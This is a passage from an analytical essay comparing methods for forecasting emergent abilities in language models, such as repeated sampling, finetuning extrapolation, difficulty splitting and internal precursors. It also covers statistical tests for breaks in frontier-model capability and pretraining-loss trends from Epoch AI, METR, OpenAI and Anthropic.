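| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The per-question forecast for the code series was off by 0.05 percent of the true value. This is the paper's headline result, but it is much better than the paper's other results. On Emoji Movie, in which the model names a film from a row of emoji, the same method was off by 19 percent and a single curve did better. For questions that small models almost never solve, the per-question method also uses the loss on the reference answer.

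The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and took roughly 2.6 times the compute to train, but it still solved Emoji Movie questions only about once in 400 attempts. The experiment therefore shows that success can grow predictably while it is too rare for an ordinary test to detect, but none of the models reached a useful level of ability.

Some tasks also depart from the straight line. The team tested eight tasks whose prompt examples follow deliberately unusual patterns. On five of them, success grew faster with model size than the law predicts. On the other three, the smallest models failed in all 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the shape of the curve.

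Hu and colleagues prove that requiring several steps can't explain this acceleration. If each step follows the law, the slowest-improving step eventually limits the whole task, so growth slows down relative to the law. They suggest instead that a network may contain several circuits that can each solve the task, and that the best one determines the success rate:

−ln P = min(c_1 N^(−α_1), c_2 N^(−α_2), ...)

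If one circuit starts out worse than another but improves faster with model size, it eventually overtakes the other, and the scaling curve has a kink at that size. Below the kink, nearly all the successes come from the slower-improving circuit, so even perfect measurements of them reveal little about the faster-improving one. The team fitted this formula to curves it had already seen and did not use it to predict new ones.

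PassUntil also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because random guessing succeeds too often. Even where it works, it takes a lot of compute. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, measuring 100 questions takes about 10 million answers, each of which needs an automatic check.

### Finetuning and extrapolating back

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) train models that still score at chance on a task further, using examples of that task. This finetuning moves the threshold to weaker models, and more examples move it further. The researchers measure the threshold after finetuning on different amounts of data, then extrapolate to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

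Their formula is

score = B + A × max(E(D) − L, 0), with E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Here L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score below the threshold, and E(D) is the loss at which scores begin to rise after finetuning on D examples. The curve has a kink at E(D), like the one Du and colleagues found. Setting D to the number of examples in the prompt gives the forecast for a model without finetuning.

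Snell and colleagues ran their main tests on OpenLLaMA, a family of public models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to intermediate versions of the 3-billion-parameter model and used the larger models to find the actual threshold. One of the four tasks was CoLA, in which a model judges whether sentences are grammatical.

| Task | Predicted threshold (loss) | 90% range | Actual threshold | Furthest successful forecast (compute) |
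|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.825–1.869 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.813–2.003 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.712–1.804 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |

The best estimate for GSM8K lies just outside its range because the researchers calculated the two separately. The last column compares the compute of the first model past the threshold with that of the most advanced model needed for a successful forecast.

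Snell and colleagues count a forecast as successful if it comes within 0.1 of the actual loss. This margin is generous, since Meta's 13-billion- and 34-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 models also differ by 0.1, and the larger one took 2.6 times the compute to train on the same 2 trillion tokens. The errors in the table are smaller, between 0.003 and 0.064. But the actual thresholds for MMLU and CoLA fall outside the 90 percent ranges, so the ranges were too narrow for half the tasks.

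Small changes in the data could also change the fits a lot. The researchers drew two random samples of examples for each amount of finetuning data. On CommonsenseQA, the error was 1.557 using only one of the samples and 0.035 using only the other. Removing the latest version of the small model raised the error on the same task from 0.003 to 0.985, with a 90 percent range of 0.858 to 1.800. On GSM8K, the forecast failed when they removed the three latest versions but succeeded when they removed four, and the 3.9 in the table reflects that later success. A forecaster who didn't know the actual result could not have told which of these fits to trust.

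It is unclear why finetuning moves the threshold. Varying the number of examples in the prompt had little effect on MMLU, but even a very restricted update to the model's parameters moved the threshold about as far as full finetuning did. We would expect this if the model already had most of the ability and finetuning made it usable. Snell and colleagues also leave open the possibility that finetuning speeds up a change that further pretraining would have produced.

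They also tried to predict which of two training corpora would produce the ability earlier. The two versions of OpenLLaMA were trained on different data, so they measured the loss of both on the same web text. They correctly predicted that the second version's MMLU threshold would be at a higher loss than the first's. The predicted thresholds were 2.311 for the second version and 2.254 for the first, and the actual values were 2.318 and 2.226. Part of the gap between the versions may come from the tokenizer, which also changed.

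The most ambitious forecast used APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which LLaMA 2 models with 7 billion, 13 billion and 70 billion parameters solved 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16 percent of problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters. The 90 percent range was roughly 250 billion to 500 billion, though a different uncertainty estimate gave 225 billion to 830 billion. Training a 325-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data would take 4.6 times the compute used for the largest LLaMA 2 model. They could not check the forecast because no larger model in the series was available.

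APPS would be a good test for comparing the two methods. Correct programs are practically impossible to guess, so researchers could also use PassUntil to measure the same models, then compare the two forecasts before anyone trains the larger model.

### Opposite trends in easy and hard questions

A flat average can hide changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, studied this with 56 public models and six multiple-choice tasks on which scores had risen suddenly. They scored each answer as −(1 − p)², where p is the probability of the correct option after rescaling the options' probabilities to sum to 1. They then sorted the questions by average score among models below the threshold.

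On easy questions, scores generally rose with compute, fell, and then rose again. On hard questions, they fell and then rose. Suppose that easy questions score 40, 50, 40 and 60 percent in successively larger models, while hard questions score 10, 0, 10 and 20 percent. With equal numbers of each, the average is 25, 25, 25 and 40 percent. The average appears to jump at the fourth model, although scores in both groups were changing before then.

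One MMLU question shows how a model can get worse before it gets better. It asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.18 and gave a higher one to an option that would be right without the "doesn't". A model that learns the physics before it learns to handle the negation will do worse than one that guesses. Wu and Lo suggest that the curves for easy questions are linked to double descent, whose error curves have the same shape upside down, but they do not test this explanation directly.

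They found no such pattern on three tasks without a sudden improvement, where performance on most groups of questions improved steadily. This comparison matters because they sorted the questions using some of the same models whose trends they then plotted. The next models would tend to do better anyway on questions that ended up in the hard group partly through bad luck. The three comparison tasks suggest that this effect is not the whole explanation for the pattern.

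Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, has four steps:

- Divide the questions into easy, medium and hard groups.
- Fit a polynomial of degree 5 to the easy group's scores and one of degree 2 to the hard group's, using only models below the threshold.
- Extend both curves and average them. The medium group is left out because it behaves much like the average of the other two.
- Convert the result to accuracy, using the nearly linear relation between the two measures in the smaller models.

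On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the rise, while an S-shaped curve fitted directly to accuracy missed it. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve gave a reasonable forecast but missed the acceleration. On analogical similarity, the S-shaped curve stayed flat, while Slice-and-Sandwich predicted too large a rise. Wu and Lo present their main comparison in plots without reporting a numerical error, so their results can't be compared precisely with those of the other methods.

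These tests don't show how early the method could have given a warning. Wu and Lo identified each threshold by eye from the full results and used every model below it for the fit. For MMLU, they used models up to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, where accuracy begins to rise. The forecasts extend to around 10^24 FLOP, well past the threshold, but they start right next to it.

The choice of polynomials also partly determines the forecast. A degree-2 curve fitted to scores that fall and then level off must eventually turn upwards, and Wu and Lo chose the degrees knowing that both groups improve beyond the threshold. A fairer test would fix the formulas in advance, cut off the data at several points well below the threshold, and include tasks that never improve.

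### Precursors inside the network

When an ability needs several parts, one that forms early may give advance warning of the ability. For example, if "A B" appears in a text and "A" appears again later, a transformer can predict "B" using two attention heads in different layers. A previous-token head adds information to each token about the token before it. An induction head then uses that information to find what followed the earlier "A" and copy it. This is a basic form of in-context learning, picking up a pattern from the prompt without further training.

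Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, uses the previous-token head to predict when induction will appear. For each kind of head, Dong measures how strongly the best example in the network attends to the right token, and dates its appearance to the training step at which this score first reaches 0.5. On five Pythia models, the two dates had a nearly constant ratio:

induction step = 1.241 × previous-token step

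Dong fixed the ratio and applied it to six other models. All six forecasts were within 25 percent of the actual step, with a median error of 5 percent. A version that needs less compute, using a single attention score from step 512 of 143,000, had a median error of 12.8 percent. Randomly chosen heads gave an error of 42.5 percent, so the previous-token head provides useful information.

The six models were similar to the original five. Five were Pythia models trained on the same data with duplicates removed, and the sixth was a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, outside the range of sizes used to fit the ratio. OLMo-1B, which has a different design and training data, gave a ratio of 1.244, so the result is not limited to Pythia. All the models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and the forecasts made in advance covered only induction.

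The method predicts when an event will occur within a training run that has already begun. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) reports that induction heads appear at around step 1,000 in all seven Pythia models it examined. At a ratio of 1.241, the previous-token head would reach the same level at about step 800, giving roughly 200 steps of warning, or 0.14 percent of the run. Because the timing is so similar across these models, a forecaster could also do fairly well by assuming that a new Pythia model will learn induction at about the same step. Predictions from the precursor would be more impressive if the timing varied widely between models.

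The point in training when a precursor appears also doesn't show whether a model is large enough to develop a later ability. Dong tracked a harder task, in which models learn new labels from a few examples in the prompt. Models learned to do this at about step 12,400 with 160 million parameters, step 3,933 with 410 million and step 3,822 with 1 billion. The 70-million-parameter model had not learned it by the end of training.

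Training data can also prevent a part from forming. In a separate experiment, Dong continued training a 70-million-parameter model on plain text mixed with passages of repeated tokens. Induction never appeared in 12 runs with up to 26 percent repeated passages, but appeared in 4 of 5 runs with 28 percent. Below the threshold, it did not appear even when larger batches gave the model more tokens. To forecast this kind of ability, the forecaster needs to know the composition of the data as well as the amount of compute.

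### Can the timing be predicted?

Dong presents the six forecasts as a counterexample to two other findings. By Dong's account, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Phase Transitions in Attention* that emergence in ordinary attention is intrinsically unpredictable, and Baherwani and colleagues conclude that its timing depends on the random starting values.

Lavie and colleagues analyse a single attention layer that learns to copy the previous token. They consider two solutions, attending equally to every token and attending only to the previous one. The second becomes more probable as the training data grows, and it overtakes the first at around 300 examples. With softmax attention, the standard kind, the network then switches abruptly to the second solution and its loss drops. With linear attention, a simplified variant, the copying pattern develops gradually. The researchers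 confirmed this difference by training networks in the usual way.

This result is compatible with Dong's. The copying layer that Lavie and colleagues study does the same job as a previous-token head, which is Dong's precursor, so it could appear without warning and still help predict induction. An abrupt change can also be predictable, and Lavie and colleagues' theory gives the amount of data at which the switch occurs. But they know the task and its correct attention pattern in advance, which a forecaster studying an unfamiliar ability would not.

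Baherwani's result is also consistent with a useful precursor. The repeated Pythia runs learned the same ability at quite different times, which limits any forecast made before training begins. But if runs that form the previous-token head late also form the induction head late, the precursor would still help once training is under way. Dong found such a link in small networks trained from scratch, where the lengths of successive stages had a correlation of 0.89 across random seeds. Researchers could test this directly by applying the fixed ratio to each of the ten Pythia runs at a given size. If it predicted the timing equally well for early and late runs, the precursor would explain much of the variation between them.

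Dong's explanation for the constant ratio is less certain than the ratio itself. It treats the formation of the last missing part as a rare random event, and each extra part that must align multiplies the expected wait by a fixed factor. This predicts the ratio of average times, but single runs should still vary. If the wait after the precursor were completely random in this sense and averaged 0.241 times the precursor's date, the median error would be about 12 percent. The observed error of 5 percent suggests a more regular process, although six models are too few to be sure.

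### What the forecaster must already know

The methods differ most in what they require before a forecast can begin:

| Method | What it needs | How far ahead it worked | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | A task with almost no chance of guessing right, and an automatic check | About 2.6 times the compute | A faster-improving circuit can take over |
| Finetuning | The model's parameters and hundreds or thousands of solved examples | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Results can depend on which examples and model versions are used |
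| Splitting by difficulty | Many multiple-choice questions and option probabilities from many models | From the threshold onwards; no lead before it shown | The chosen curves assume an eventual rise |
| Internal precursor | The ability's parts and the order in which they form | About 24 percent more training steps in the same run | Tested in advance only for induction |

Repeated sampling requires the least knowledge of how an ability works. An evaluator only needs to recognize a correct answer and doesn't need access to the model's parameters. The method would suit programming or mathematics better than persuasion or long research projects, where there may be no reliable automatic check and each attempt may require a lot of resources.

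Finetuning can find a threshold even when the ordinary score carries no information, and it works on multiple-choice tests. But it requires examples of the behaviour being forecast. Snell and colleagues warn that it may work less well for agents that have to combine many skills, since finetuning on one task may not teach the other skills. They also note that it forecasts across a fourfold increase in compute, far less than the thousandfold increase in forecasts that OpenAI reported for abilities already above chance.

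Precursors are the most demanding to use, because someone must already have trained a model that has the ability. Dong finds an ability's parts by disabling attention heads one at a time in a model that has just acquired it, then checks which part formed first. The search has to happen soon after the ability appears, because larger and later models develop redundant copies, and disabling any single head then makes little difference. Precursors are therefore more useful for monitoring the next training run of a familiar kind than for predicting an ability that no model has yet.

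Another approach is to replace the target with a simpler task that small models can already do. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes such proxy tasks as small-scale tests that correlate strongly with abilities that emerge later. The forecaster has to know which simple task is a good proxy, which is hard to establish before any model has the harder ability.

All these methods need someone to name the ability and devise a test for it, so they can't find the threshold of an ability that nobody has thought to test. Hu's team needs a rule for deciding which answers pass, Snell's team needs solved examples, and Wu and Lo need questions with known answers. Dong needs a behaviour to look for when disabling heads.

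A forecaster can still combine these forecasts with the constant rate of thresholds used earlier for an unknown break. For APPS, the finetuning forecast of 250 billion to 500 billion parameters could replace that rate, preferably with a wider range because the method's ranges often missed. For abilities without a test, the forecaster would still have only the assumed rate, so even perfect forecasts for the most obvious dangers would not change the estimated chance of an untested one.

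## Detecting breaks in the progress of frontier models

An ability that nobody tests for can still affect overall progress. If it helps with many tasks, the best models will start to improve faster than before, and a statistician can look for that change in the record of past scores. The difficulty is that these records show scores by release date, not by compute. The yearly rate is a product of two factors:

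improvement per year = improvement per tenfold increase in effective compute × tenfold increases per year

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. A trend in performance over calendar time can break because performance starts to improve at a different rate with effective compute, or because effective compute starts to grow at a different rate. An emergence threshold can cause the first change, but so can a new kind of training. A laboratory that buys chips faster or finds better data can cause the second. A break in the trend therefore does not by itself show that models have crossed a threshold.

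Better data alone can greatly improve a model's performance. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined the public model designs and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, since losses on different training texts are not comparable. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44. Scores would therefore have risen over those six years even if nobody had increased compute, and a much better text collection could have caused a break in the trend. Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for large models.

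### Estimating the date

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. To look for a break, Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted a line with one bend:

score = a + b × t + c × max(t − T, 0)

Here t is the release date, T is the date of the break, b is the slope before it and b + c is the slope after it. This method is called segmented regression. The program tried 5,000 possible dates, found the best a, b and c for each, and kept the date with the smallest total squared error. That date was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

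A commenter on the forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objected to a similar comparison that extra parameters always improve the fit. This is why scores such as AICc, mentioned earlier, penalize them. A common alternative is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. Leaving out a constant, it is

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln n

where n is the number of points, RSS is the total squared error and k is the number of parameters. Lower is better. With 17 points, each parameter costs ln 17, or 2.8. The bent line has two more parameters than the straight one, so it has to improve the first term by at least 5.7. It cut the squared error by about 40 percent, which improved that term by about 9.

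| Model | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Line with one bend | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Epoch converts the difference in BIC into a Bayes factor of 5.7, so someone who began with even odds should now put the chance of a break at about 85 percent. This is moderate evidence, and probably a little weaker than it looks. Even if there is no real break, a search over thousands of dates has many chances to fit noise, and the penalty for a single parameter may not fully correct for that. Epoch also compared the bent line only with a straight one, and a curve that steepens gradually could fit just as well.

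Epoch used a bootstrap to test how precisely it had estimated the date of the break. It drew models from its dataset at random, allowing repeats, identified which would have set records, and fitted the bent line again. After many repetitions, the middle 90 percent of the estimated dates ran from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, and the ratio of the two slopes ranged from 1.3 to 3.1. The data therefore support an acceleration much better than they support any particular month for it.

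The obvious candidate for a cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, just outside that range. They could still be the cause, because Epoch's formula requires the two lines to meet and so cannot represent a jump. In a later update, Epoch AI found that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Straight lines through the two groups of record-setters in that update are about 5 points apart in September 2024 and, if extended backwards, meet about seven months earlier. A bent line would therefore tend to put the break in early 2024 even if nothing had changed until September.

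### Testing eight curves on later data

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves by how well they predicted scores they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, predicted the scores of later ones, then added one more observation and repeated. The main measure was the prediction error over the six months after the last observation in the fit.

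The candidates included a straight line, a line with a possible bend, and several smooth curves that steepen over time, including a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. Another used two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others.

Epoch applied these to four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models
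- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code

On the first three, progress had clearly accelerated since 2023, and the two unconnected lines predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump, and their line was two to three times as steep. In the piecewise model, this break is both a jump and a kink.

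WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break might not show up. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

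Epoch tested how much the ranking of curves depended on a few models by removing each observation in turn, or a tenth of the data at a time for daily series, and checking whether a different curve ranked first. On each of the three measures, several of the steepening curves came close to the top-ranked one. The acceleration is therefore well supported, but its exact shape is uncertain, and the possible shapes give very different forecasts a few years ahead.

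The label "reasoning" also covers several changes that came within a few months of one another, including more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. Epoch can't separate their effects. A forecaster also could not have used the winning curve before September 2024, because there were no reasoning models to fit the second line to.

### The scale can create or hide a break

METR defines a model's time horizon as the time a human takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI estimated that growth in this measure accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024. The change looks larger in *METR Time Horizons*, a post about a later METR update. It compares the original estimate that time horizons double every 7 months with an estimate of about 3.5 months for recent models.

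Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans doesn't seem to explain the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3.

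Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In principle, a model series that improved at a constant rate would appear to speed up when it entered the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down when it left.

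The actual record went the other way. In Epoch's copy of METR's data, the longest horizon grew from about 5 minutes in March 2023 to 30 minutes in October 2024, and then to 289 minutes by November 2025. The slower growth came in the range where Fithian finds progress easy. Correcting for difficulty would therefore probably make the acceleration larger. (The last figure is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 109 to 1,225 minutes.)

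A faster trend may also be temporary. A comment in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the compute used for reinforcement learning was quickly catching up with that used for pretraining. Once it caught up, this source of extra growth would end, having moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year. As of June 2026, however, the record on Epoch's index was still rising along the steeper line.

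### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's base models, which have completed pretraining but not the later stages of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the 13 models since GPT-3.5 for METR. All the losses were measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. A line with one bend, fitted to these losses, has its break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast.

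An ordinary scaling law would not produce this, because the yearly drop in loss should get smaller if effective compute grows by the same factor every year. Something must have changed, but a threshold is only one possibility. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show whether the 2026 models simply used much more compute. Telling a threshold apart from a better recipe would also require OpenAI to publish smaller runs that used the new recipe.

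The factor of seven is less certain than the acceleration. It ranges from four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). One reason is that the earlier slope is close to zero, so a small change in it greatly changes the ratio. The earlier decline was also uneven. At 0.022 a year, the loss would have fallen by less than 0.1 over the whole period before the break, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was about 0.08. The curve was then nearly flat for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the larger GPT-4.5 did better.

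Mowshowitz also reports several worries about the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. If each new token covered 5 percent more text, an equally skilled model's loss per token would be about 5 percent higher. At GPT-4's level, that is an increase of about 0.045, equal to two years of progress at the slower rate. Real improvement after GPT-4 could then have looked like a plateau, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so it can't explain a drop that began in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but unlikely.

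A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind on pretraining and then caught up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could have followed it with a few larger runs, using computing capacity it had accumulated in the meantime. gw is not certain of this explanation, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for omitting it.

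This objection seems strong to us only on timing, since the evidence for it is mostly public remarks. OpenAI's loss fell by roughly 0.045 a year on average across the slow and fast periods. If the objection is right and 2026 was mainly a year of catching up, the rate should drop back towards that average once OpenAI has used up the delayed improvements. Going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities, would take about 16 months at the average rate and 5 months at the fast one.

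A lasting acceleration could also follow a period of catching up. Lorica notes that Pachocki thinks a burst of better training algorithms, partly discovered by AI, could come as early as 2027. Since he places this burst in the future, Pachocki presumably does not think AI-made discoveries were the main cause of the 2026 drop.

### Why the capability indices did not bend in 2026

If lower loss makes models more capable, a sharp drop in loss should also show up in capability scores. The early 2026 break in OpenAI's loss has not clearly done so, since neither Epoch's index nor METR's has a matching break. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used METR's index alongside time horizons.

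Three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a 5 December note, which Techkoll summarizes. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use a long output, for example to work through a problem step by step. Improvement in the second skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss hardly changes. Both indices let models write at length, and the balance between the two skills has shifted from one OpenAI model to the next. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

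Several pairs of OpenAI models support the first part of the explanation. The two models in each pair had similar pretraining losses, according to Lorica for GPT-4o and o3 and to Mowshowitz for the others. The scores come from Epoch's latest table:

| Models with similar loss | Time between releases | Index scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 | 33 months | 126 and 153 | 27 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 11 months | 129 and 147 | 18 |
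| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 | 14 months | 138 and 159 | 21 |

The scores quoted earlier, 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, put that gain at 22 points. On either set of figures, the gain equals at least three years of progress for models without reasoning, which Epoch found improved by 6 points a year. Someone who followed only pretraining loss would have missed it. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki acknowledges in his own post that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

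In the 4 December post that published Anthropic's loss curve, Kaplan also attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the curve runs from Claude 1 to unreleased internal models. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. By METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been nearly flat. That fits gw's account, because a company that had not fallen behind would have less to catch up on.

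Open models make it possible to estimate how much later training contributes. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov predicted the index scores of 19 open reasoning models from their release dates and their base models' loss. At equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent range 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress came from something other than lower pretraining loss. The result was nearly the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other material. This weakens the objection that OpenAI's curve mainly reflects more code in the training data, though Ivanov is unsure how far the finding applies to closed models.

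A weak point in METR's explanation, however, is that it requires something of a coincidence. If pretraining began to contribute much more in 2026 and the index kept rising at the same rate, later training must have begun to contribute less at about the same time.

The index may also have bent by an amount still too small to detect. Epoch's 90 percent range for a recent model extends about 3 points either way. If the errors are independent, the slope between two models released six months apart is uncertain by about 8 points a year, more than half of the current trend.

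### One break per laboratory

The industry's record combines the records of several laboratories, so it can bend when one laboratory overtakes another. Suppose laboratory A's best score is 140 and rises by 8 points a year, while laboratory B's is 130 and rises by 16. B overtakes A after 15 months, and the slope of the combined record doubles, although neither laboratory's rate of improvement has changed.

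The blogger nostalgebraist applied this kind of analysis to Epoch's index in late 2026, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), and found that the acceleration of 2024 was mainly OpenAI's. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled that year and its models took over the record, while Anthropic's slope did not change. Anthropic's slope roughly doubled in late 2025. Because it had initially been slightly steeper than OpenAI's, Anthropic then caught up and took the lead.

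OpenAI's and Anthropic's similar breaks may have the same cause, nostalgebraist suggests: large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic would have adopted later. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's break to AI coding agents that speed up the company's research, but nobody explained OpenAI's break that way, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. In nostalgebraist's account, each laboratory sped up once, by a factor of about two. If the industry had instead accelerated twice, its record would now be rising about four times as fast as before 2024.

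The argument is a good reason not to count the two breaks as separate accelerations of the whole field. It explains Anthropic's break less well, because either a change of training method or AI-assisted research could have doubled the slope, and both could have contributed. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because a change of training method that each laboratory makes once gives no reason to expect another doubling, whereas AI-assisted research could speed up again as the models improve.

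The shape of Anthropic's break is uncertain too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's graph of index scores for Anthropic's models with other trend lines. METR had fitted a slope of 29 points a year to the recent models and argued against a jump with no change in slope. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos, a larger model class, also matched the data well if the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. A larger model scoring above the previous trend would be closer to the piecewise model than faster research would. To test for a threshold, though, Anthropic would need to train models of several sizes between Opus and Mythos with the same recipe and check whether the scores jump partway.
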